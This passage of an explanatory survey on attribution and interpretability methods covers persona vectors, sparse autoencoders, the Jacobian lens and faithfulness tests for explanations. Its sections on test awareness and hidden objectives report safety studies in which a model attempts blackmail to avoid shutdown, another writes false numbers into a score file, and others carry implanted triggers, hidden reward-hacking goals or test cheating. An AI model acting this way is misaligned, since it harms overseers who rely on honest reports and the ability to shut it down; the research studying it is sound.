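
The searches use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the best settings found so far. Without varied images, a search might produce only people with blue eyes, and eye colour could then wrongly appear to be part of the cause. A rule-learning algorithm then looks for conditions that separate the failures from the successes. One such rule might be that the network misjudges the gaze when the driver's head is turned by more than 60° and the illumination angle is above 45°.

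Engineers can use such a rule to estimate how often the condition it describes will occur on the road. They can also test the rule by generating new images that satisfy it, which they can't do with a cluster that has no rule. In experiments on head pose and face landmarks, Fahmy and colleagues report that SEDE's rules identified conditions under which accuracy dropped by up to 80%. Retraining on images generated from the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

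The rules can only include features that the simulator can vary. In the HUDD experiments, some eye-closure failures shared narrow, almond-shaped eyes, but the simulator had no setting for eye shape. A rule learned from that simulator could describe the light and the angle of the head, but not the shape of the eyes.

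## Relevance and internal directions in language models

The failures in the previous section each involved a single output, such as a wrong class for one image. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Relevance scores for the words in the user's prompt therefore leave out much of what shapes a long answer.

### Scoring a whole answer

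An attribution method needs one number to explain. In one of its tests, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) explains only the first token of the answer. To cover an answer of n tokens, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all its tokens:

log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer.

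Each term treats the earlier part of the answer as given, which can hide the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt contains a report of an obstacle, and the model writes "obstacle" and then "brake". The probability of "obstacle" is 0.9 with the report and 0.1 without it. Once "obstacle" is in the text, "brake" has a probability of 0.99 with or without the report. The report therefore adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the score for "obstacle" and nothing to the score for "brake". An investigator who looked only at "brake" would conclude that the report had no effect on braking, although without the report the model would probably have written something else first.

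*DeltaTrace* (2026) explains this kind of difference for a whole response. It scores the same response twice, once with the full input and once with the source tokens masked, and divides the difference among those tokens. In the example, the report would get 2.2 in total. Because the response stays fixed, the token scores still don't show what the model would have written without the report.

The prompt's indirect influence through generated text matters more as the answer grows. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) estimates the direct contribution of every token to every later one, in models that take images and text, to follow evidence through the intermediate reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the input's share of the attribution tends to start high and decline gradually over the answer, as the model relies more on its own earlier text. A heatmap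 over the prompt is therefore least informative about the end of a long answer, where the decision often appears.

Token scores also measure only the relevance of words in the text. If a model pursues a hidden objective, the text may contain no word that reveals it. Researchers have therefore applied similar methods to the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to.

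### Persona vectors

The simplest way to find a direction for a trait is to subtract one average from another. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model:

1. Generate pairs of responses to the same questions, one that should show the trait and one that should not.
2. Have another language model rate each response for the trait from 0 to 100, and keep the pairs in which the first response scores at least 50 and the second scores less.
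3. Average the activations of each response over its tokens, at one layer.
4. Subtract the second average from the first in each pair, and take the mean of the differences.

The result is a persona vector v. The projection of a new activation vector h onto v measures how far h lies in the direction of the trait. Steering adds αv to h during a run to test whether the direction affects behaviour.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes earlier work that found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors predicted how training on a narrow task would shift a model's character. Steering confirmed that they had an effect, since adding the vector induced misaligned behaviour and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour. The connection is plausible because fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream, which is the same as steering if that vector is αv.

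*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used the projection onto the "evil" vector to monitor a model trained to behave maliciously only when its prompt contained a trigger. The projection rose sharply along with the malicious behaviour when the trigger was present, but this pattern did not appear without it. Such a monitor would miss the disposition if no test prompt contained the trigger.

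Steering a model successfully along a direction does not show that the model normally uses that direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers with ready-made vectors for roles, using random vectors of the same strength as controls. The role vectors reduced sycophancy about as well as the purpose-built one, so more than one direction can produce the effect. The meaning of a vector can also change during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors' geometry kept shifting, and that the shifts corresponded to different versions of the persona. For example, sadism became more common early in the development of the "evil" persona. Engineers who monitor a trait therefore have reason to recompute and retest its vector after further training.

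### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied principal component analysis to vectors for whole characters. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations over answers to 240 questions to get a vector for each role. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. The first component was very similar in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' default assistant behaviour was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

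The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Lu and colleagues recommend this difference over the first principal component because that component may not have the same meaning in another model. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when discussing coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

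The researchers tested whether drift matters by having each model play a role in the first turn and then making a harmful request in the second. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, so position alone accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default assistant, but models gave more harmful answers as the demon, so the axis measures distance from the default rather than harm.

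They also tested an intervention that limits the drift:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it. If the limit τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v. If the projection is already above 2, nothing changes. On prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona willing to help with harmful requests, this cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% in two of the models, with no loss across four capability benchmarks.

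The researchers chose the layers and the limit using these same results, so the reduction on new prompts may be smaller. The unmodified models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of such prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave at least a quarter of the responses harmful.

### Sparse autoencoders

A persona vector requires someone to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. In its basic form, it computes

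a = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + b′,

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and its coefficient aᵢ is the activation of feature i. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most coefficients at 0, with λ setting its strength. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

One widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, expands a vector of 768 activations into 32,768 features and then selects a few of them for each input. Unlike principal component analysis, this is not dimensionality reduction.

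The two sensor readings can again stand in for activations. A dictionary might have three directions, one for the radar, one for the camera and one for both together. The point (1, 1) can be represented by the third direction with a coefficient of about 1.41, or by the other two with coefficients of 1 each, which total 2 and so incur a larger penalty. A muddy lens, at (1, 0), uses only the radar's direction. The fault therefore has its own feature, whereas the first principal component merged it with other recordings. But the penalty distorts the reconstruction. With λ = 0.2, the best coefficient for the muddy lens is 0.9, so the autoencoder returns (0.9, 0).

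*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the units the model computes with. It makes a similar point about linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations trained on labelled examples to predict a concept. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

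Sparse autoencoders have nevertheless performed worse than these simple probes on practical tasks. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes restricted to sparse-autoencoder features, particularly on prompts unlike the training data. A probe is therefore the natural first choice when engineers already know which concept to monitor and have labelled examples. Autoencoders may still help find concepts that nobody thought to label.

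Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs argue for building the concepts into the model instead. Their 8-billion-parameter model routes its computation through a layer of labelled and unlabelled concepts. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output score, so the explanation is complete, although the labels can still be wrong. They report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

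### Estimating the effect of a feature

Activation patching measures how much an internal activation matters by replacing its value a with the value a′ from another input and running the rest of the model. Testing every activation this way takes one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient:

(a′ − a) × ∂f/∂a.

Like gradient times input, this method fails where the output has saturated. For the either-sensor network at (1, 1), it wrongly estimates that replacing both readings with 0 would not change the output.

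Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores for sparse-autoencoder features with the measured effects of changing those features. They trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the features at one layer of GPT-2 Small. The probe was 76.1% accurate. They selected 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews. For each feature, they computed an average SHAP score over 2,000 reviews, then increased the feature inside the language model and measured the change in how likely the model was to produce "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

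| Score for each feature | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP score | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weight in the probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The correlation with direction is near zero because the sign of a feature's average SHAP score is largely a matter of chance. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score on one review is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation over 100 background reviews. Averaging over the 2,000 scored reviews leaves the weight multiplied by the difference between two sample means. Both samples come from the same collection, so either mean may be larger. For example, a feature with a weight of 3 and a mean of 1.00 in the scored reviews gets an average score of −0.06 if the background mean is 1.02, and +0.06 if it is 0.98. The sign of the probe weight does not depend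 on these sample means.

Scores for individual sentences matched the direction of the effect better than the averaged scores did, but still not reliably. Among active features, their average correlation with that direction was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

With a small neural network as the probe, scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The methods can therefore agree without correctly identifying what matters to the model. Part of the gap may arise because the scores explained the probe, whereas the intervention changed the language model, which may rely on other features. The study covers one layer of a small model and one task, and most of the correlations were not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

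In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the SHAP scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, the scores did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Scores like these might therefore not show that a model responded to a missing warning.

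Attribution graphs extend the gradient calculation to chains of features. Each node is a feature at one layer and token position, and each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another on a particular input. The features don't reproduce the activations exactly, so the graph also needs error nodes for the difference. If features contribute 0.7 to an output score of 1 and error nodes contribute 0.3, 30% of the score is unexplained. Even a graph with small errors may need checking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two studies that gave contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same model's internal mechanism.

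### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph can trace what caused a particular output, but it doesn't list the concepts that an activation could lead the model to express. A method by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does. Their Jacobian lens starts from an average derivative,

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t],

which states how a small change in a layer's activation at position t alters the final layer at the same or any later position t′. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make more likely, now or later. The list requires one matrix multiplication per layer, and no labels.

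The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested the lens on the company's Claude models. They split the activation pattern for a concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced its choice with another inside the model. Again, a small share of the variance had most of the effect. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder.

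### Awareness of being tested

In one of the safety experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It found that an executive who planned to shut the model down that day was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the second group of words mattered by removing the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and related words at every position in the middle and later layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

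| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The intervention is evidence that these directions represent the model's awareness of being tested and help prevent blackmail. Other factors also seem to prevent it, because the model still declined in 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds. Comparing this result with the effect of removing unrelated directions of equal size would show how specific the effect is.

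For a safety assessor, this result makes the zero in the first column weaker evidence of good behaviour. If the model behaves well partly because of signs that it is being tested, it could behave differently where those signs are missing. The 7% comes from an altered model in an invented situation, so it is not an estimate of the blackmail rate in real use.

The researchers also used the lens to build a score for test awareness, which compares the probability of "fictional" and "simulation" with that of 100 unrelated words. They checked the score against another tool, which translates activations into sentences, at about 94,000 positions in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. The other tool flagged 198 of these positions. In a sample, a flagged position had a higher score than an unflagged one 85% of the time. But flagged positions are so rare that a score threshold that caught half of them and 5%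 of the rest would give about 99 hits and 4,700 false alarms.

As expected, steering the model towards "test" raised the score and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it, on all six sets of prompts. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real use also had the expected effect, lowering the score on all eleven sets, significantly on eight. But six of sixteen evaluations scored no higher than ordinary conversations with Claude, so a low score doesn't prove that a model mistakes a test for real use.

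### Deception and hidden objectives

Researchers also applied the lens to individual cases. In one, from the system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer without explanation, and the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the results. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system the file described, and the lens listed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false numbers. These readings fit what happened, but the researchers selected the cases and did not confirm the readings by removing the directions.

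Models with a deliberately implanted fault allow a better comparison. Earlier researchers had trained one such model to exploit biases in the scoring models used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this objective. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words, even for neutral prompts such as a multiplication. Neither word appeared for a model without the objective. However, the researchers who examined the model knew which words to look for, and most of the list consisted of ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". An auditor without that knowledge might overlook "reward" and "bias".

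The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared four stages of its training on 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the top ten. The version without the harmful training showed almost none. The words were already common after training on documents about cheating, before the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They became more common after reinforcement learning and less common after safety training. The signal could therefore reflect familiarity with cheating as well as an intention to cheat. It was absent on prompts unrelated to coding, so an audit using only general conversation would have missed it.

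A training experiment gave more direct evidence of cause. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. Removing the directions for 63 ethics-related words then reversed part of the improvement, raising the model's score on a deception benchmark (lower is better) from 0.05 to 0.23. The rest of the improvement must depend on other directions or on changes that the lens does not detect.

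### What the lens can miss

A model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude processed a sentence in the past tense, a linear probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When researchers told the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the ranking, but the probe for Python hardly changed. The lens and the probe measure different things, so an engineer who relied on only one would miss one of these changes.

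Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might similarly bypass the directions that the lens detects. The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it does not show how those concepts relate. A reader who sees "user", "deceive" and "model" in a list cannot tell who is deceiving whom. The lens's output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

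The researchers also gave the lens to an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. It did modestly better than an auditor with sparse-autoencoder features on four claims and worse on one. On four of the six transcripts, it roughly matched an auditor with the tool that translates activations into sentences. On a transcript about reward hacking, however, it scored 4.5 out of 10, while the auditor with the sentence tool scored 10. The sentence tool had an advantage because the researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that used it.

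## Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the network computes. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness. Chormai and colleagues compared heatmaps by removing image patches, and Xie and Al-Moubayed compared relevance scores with the effect of changing a feature inside a language model. Each test checks a particular claim about the network, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

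### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks whether the highest-scoring features are the ones whose loss lowers the output fastest:

1. Rank the features by relevance score.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value and record the output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Average the recorded outputs. A lower average is better.

An insertion test starts with an input made entirely of baseline values and restores the features from most to least relevant, so a higher average network output over the steps is better.

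Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct an example with four features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zeros. The output is 20 with all four features present and 0 with fewer than two. Their numbers give these deletion curves for three explanations:

| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Output after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 features | Average |
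|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 20, 8, 6, 0, 0 | 6.8 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 20, 17, 5, 0, 0 | 8.4 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 20, 18, 1, 0, 0 | 7.8 |

Explanation A has the best average because removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12. After two removals, however, the output is 1 for explanation C and 6 for A. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so A would get the same result with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A good result therefore shows that replacing the top-ranked features quickly lowers the output, but not that the score of 12 is accurate.

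Two related measures, common for text, use a single set R, usually the k highest-scoring words. With s as the probability of the predicted class,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on the set. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite the name, because it means that the set alone nearly preserves the prediction. Take the braking score at (1, 1), with the radar as the set and missing sensors at 0. Both measures are 0 for the either-sensor network, where the radar is enough but not needed, and 1 for the both-sensors network, where it is needed but not enough. An engineer would need both measures to learn this. Unlike the proofs for sufficient sets, a good sufficiency value applies only to the replacement values used in the test.

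### Infidelity

Infidelity also takes the size of the scores into account. It subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the change that the scores φ predict with the actual change:

infidelity = E[(φᵀI − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

A value of 0 means that the scores predicted every tested change exactly.

Suppose that the test removes the radar, the camera or both from the either-sensor network at (1, 1), each a third of the time. The output falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. No pair of scores can predict all three drops, since the first two require both scores to be 0 and the third requires them to add up to 1. The Shapley values, 0.5 for each sensor, have an infidelity of 0.17, and occlusion's zeros have 0.33. The lowest possible infidelity, 0.11, belongs to scores of 1/3 each, which violate completeness. If the test removed only one sensor at a time, the zeros would have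 an infidelity of 0. An infidelity value therefore means little unless the researchers state which perturbations they used.

### The effect of the replacement value

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for ResNet-50, an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed considerably when they varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as zeros, the mean, noise or shuffled pixels. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore choose a replacement that favours it.

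The problem arises even in a linear model. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5. These drops equal the gradient-times-input scores. Adding equal noise to each feature changes the output three times as much through x₁ as through x₂, which matches the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best deletion score when the test replaces features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score when it adds uniform noise.

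Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion across 11 replacements, but this stability is not reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured in the network's activations. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images still close to the data. Insertion starts with an image that has no content, so a method scores higher the sooner it makes the image resemble the training data again.

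None of the replacements tested removed the information while keeping the images close to the data. Those that removed more information moved the images further away. Even when an image consisted entirely of the replacement, the network usually still assigned it a class with confidence. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network that makes the activations in the network's second-to-last layer zero. They report a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the data.

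In a removal test, the output may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the altered input is out of distribution. An engineer worried about muddy lenses needs to know the output in either case, but a drop caused by out-of-distribution input is poor evidence of how the network uses the camera when both sensors work.

Developers can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but gives unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations don't show the discrimination. A removal test that used the same kind of inputs would probably confirm the false explanation.

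### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for remove and retrain, to separate the two effects:

1. Score the features of every training and test image.
2. Replace a set share of the highest-scoring features in each image.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of a network trained after removing random features.

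The altered images are no longer out of distribution for the new network, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed features contained useful information. A companion test, KAR, keeps the highest-scoring features and removes the rest. According to Sarpong and Commey, Hooker and colleagues showed that out-of-distribution effects alone can make a method appear faithful in ordinary removal tests.

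ROAR also has a weakness, because it measures what the new network can learn rather than what the original one used. Suppose the two sensors always agree in the recordings and the original network uses only the radar. A faithful explanation gives the radar the whole score. After the engineers remove the radar readings and retrain, the new network brakes correctly using the camera. Accuracy does not fall, so the faithful explanation fails the test. The new network can also use the shape of the removed area. If a method removes pixels in the shape of a pedestrian, the network may detect the pedestrian from the hole.

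Another approach fills the gaps with realistic content from a generative model and leaves the original network unchanged. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers then have to validate the generative model too.

### Training on masked inputs

Madsen and colleagues instead train the network to handle missing features before explaining it. Their language model learns to fill in hidden tokens. During training, they mask each token with probability t, which varies from 0 to 1, so the training texts have anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. A token's relevance score is then the change in the output when that token is masked, and the model has already been trained on such masked text.

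Faithfulness can be separated into two conditions, validity and agreement. Validity requires that the model was trained for the altered inputs used in the explanation. Agreement requires the change predicted by the scores to be within a tolerance ξ of the observed change. Training on masked inputs provides validity but does not guarantee agreement, because masking one word at a time misses redundant words, just as occlusion misses redundant sensors.

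Engineers could train a braking network in the same way by masking one sensor in some of the recordings. The test would then measure a response the network had learned. But this training may change how the network behaves, so the test cannot validate explanations of a network already in use. A mask also differs from a real fault because it marks the camera reading as missing, whereas mud on the camera produces a reading of 0, the same as an empty road.

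### Randomised parameters and labels

Other tests change the network and keep the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap useful for debugging a network has to depend on what the network learned. They proposed two checks:

- Parameter randomisation replaces the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output down or one layer at a time, and compares the heatmaps before and after.
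- Label randomisation trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network memorises its training set, with over 95% accuracy, but can only guess on new images. The researchers then compare its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same however many layers were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data.

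Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when the network's layers were randomised from the top down. A bird was still recognisable in their heatmaps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation between absolute scores before and after randomisation stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape appears in the heatmap whatever the weights are. Someone judging heatmaps by eye could therefore mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a sound explanation.

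*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeats the checks and reports that all methods that leave gradients unmodified, in which it includes DeepLIFT, responded to random parameters. It suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both checks to networks that locate objects, which are closer to a car's pedestrian detector than classifiers are.

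Noise can also produce a pass by itself, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, demonstrate. The checks often measure similarity with an index called SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmap patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, while two patches of unrelated noise give 0.005. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score.

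Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so the lake should score near 0 before and after randomisation. They observed this in VGG16. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers preserve even more information, and randomising one layer left many class scores strongly correlated with their original values.

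Binder and colleagues ran their own removal test, replacing regions with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, nearly reversing the ranking from the randomisation checks. But the removal ranking depends on the choice of replacement, so it does not show which methods are better. Binder and colleagues accept that good explanations should respond to the parameters, but they object to using the checks as the only criterion. Their point about intact lower layers does not apply once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then. The checks are therefore more useful for ruling out a method than for ranking those that pass.

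### Stability under small changes

A stability test checks whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical scores. One measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores within a small distance r of the input:

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Gradient-based methods often do badly because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the borders between its linear regions. Sarpong and Commey cite attacks that exploit these jumps, in which a barely visible change to the image changes the heatmap substantially but the prediction hardly at all.

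Stability does not imply faithfulness, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would have a max-sensitivity of 0. Unstable scores can also be correct. When a tiny change in the readings of the both-sensors network switches Integrated Gradients' whole score from one sensor to the other, the sensor that limits the output has changed too.

### Planted cues and expert markings

Researchers can also build a task in which they know the relevant features, as Rengasamy and colleagues did with their synthetic datasets. A faithful explanation can score poorly on such a test if the network learned to use other features, such as location in the experiment with stars and moons.

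In a safer design, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the network depends on it. For example, they could add a coloured dot to every training image of one class, then move the dots to images of other classes and check whether the network assigns those images to the first class. If it does, a faithful heatmap should highlight the dot. Passing this test shows that the explanation method can reveal a small, local cue in this type of network, but it is weak evidence that the method can reveal a cue that covers the whole image, such as sepia toning.

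Comparing heatmaps with expert markings tests plausibility. On a chest X-ray, researchers might take the area where the highlighted region overlaps a radiologist's outline of the disease and divide it by the total area the two cover together. If the heatmap highlights 200 grid cells, the radiologist marks 100, and 50 are in both, the result is 50/250 = 0.2.

A faithful heatmap for the network that recognised hospitals by a metal token on the scan would highlight the token and score 0, while a misleading one that highlighted the lungs would score well. Low overlap can still be a useful sign that either the explanation or the network is at fault, but another test is needed to determine which.

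### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Attribution methods often rank the same features differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, as gradients and Shapley values do for the either-sensor network.

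When methods give different explanations, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that they explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and value functions, and then measuring each method's approximation error by running it with more samples or steps. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains when all of these match.

The tests of faithfulness also give conflicting results. The table shows the results of five of them for explanations A, B and C from the deletion example. Infidelity is computed here by removing one feature at a time, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed using the two highest-scoring features.

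| Test | Better if | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | low | 0 | 25.5 | 28 | A |
| Deletion average | low | 6.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | A |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 14 | 15 | 19 | C |
| Sufficiency | low | 19 | 13 | 14 | B |
| Insertion average | high | 8 | 9.2 | 8.6 | B |

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, using infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but their example does not show how common reversals are. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, provides some evidence by correlating the rankings that different measures gave to explanation methods. Sensitivity-n, which compares the summed scores of n features with the effect of removing them, had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other measures. Infidelity did not correlate with the other measures, and neither did monotonicity, which checks whether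 the output changes steadily as features are added in order of relevance. These two measures also did not reliably distinguish the methods, so part of the disagreement may be measurement noise.

### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that finding the one correct measure cannot resolve the disagreement, because a list of scores does not specify what the scores mean about the network. Their case study is about lenders in the United States, who have to give the main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed giving the factors with the largest Shapley values as those reasons.

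Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice correctly lists the factors with the largest shares of the score but leaves out the corrections that would help the applicant most.

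| Claim about the explanation | Suitable test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on what the network learned | Parameter and label randomisation | Whether the scores are correct |
| Losing these features would lower the output | Deletion or comprehensiveness, with a replacement that imitates the expected fault | The effect of other faults |
| These features are enough for the decision | Sufficiency or insertion | Other values of the remaining features |
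| The scores predict the size of changes | Infidelity | Changes that the test did not include |
| These features carry information that the others lack | Retraining after removal | Whether the original network used it |
| Similar inputs get similar scores | Max-sensitivity | Whether the scores are correct |
| The method can reveal a certain kind of shortcut | A planted cue | Other kinds of shortcut |
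| A specialist would find it convincing | Overlap with expert markings | Whether it is faithful |

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey sets out what a study should report so that readers can judge such claims:

1. The model, its training and the exact output explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling of the scores before display.
3. The baseline.
4. The value function, or the distribution of perturbations.
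5. The path or the sampling scheme.
6. Which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error.
8. The result of at least one randomisation check.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. The known weaknesses that apply in this setting.

Sarpong and Commey's list is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its ninth item lets researchers run several measures of faithfulness and publish the most favourable result, unless they choose the measure in advance. The example entry for Integrated Gradients on an image classifier gives a blurred image as the method's baseline, 200 steps along the path and an insertion score of 0.74, but omits the replacement used in the insertion test and the score of a random ranking. Readers need both to judge whether 0.74 is a good score.

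## What relevance scores cannot establish about behaviour

An engineer can compute relevance scores correctly, report every assumption behind them and still draw a false conclusion about how the network behaves. The three braking networks, for example, have equal Shapley values but respond differently to a muddy lens. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of attribution methods has this problem for almost any question about how the output changes when a feature changes.

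### No better than guessing

The theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two descriptions of a network. For example, a slightly higher radar reading might raise the braking score or lower it. The user sees only the relevance scores for one input and applies some rule to decide. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the lowest probability of choosing the first description, over all networks that fit it.
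- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing the second description, over all networks that fit that one.

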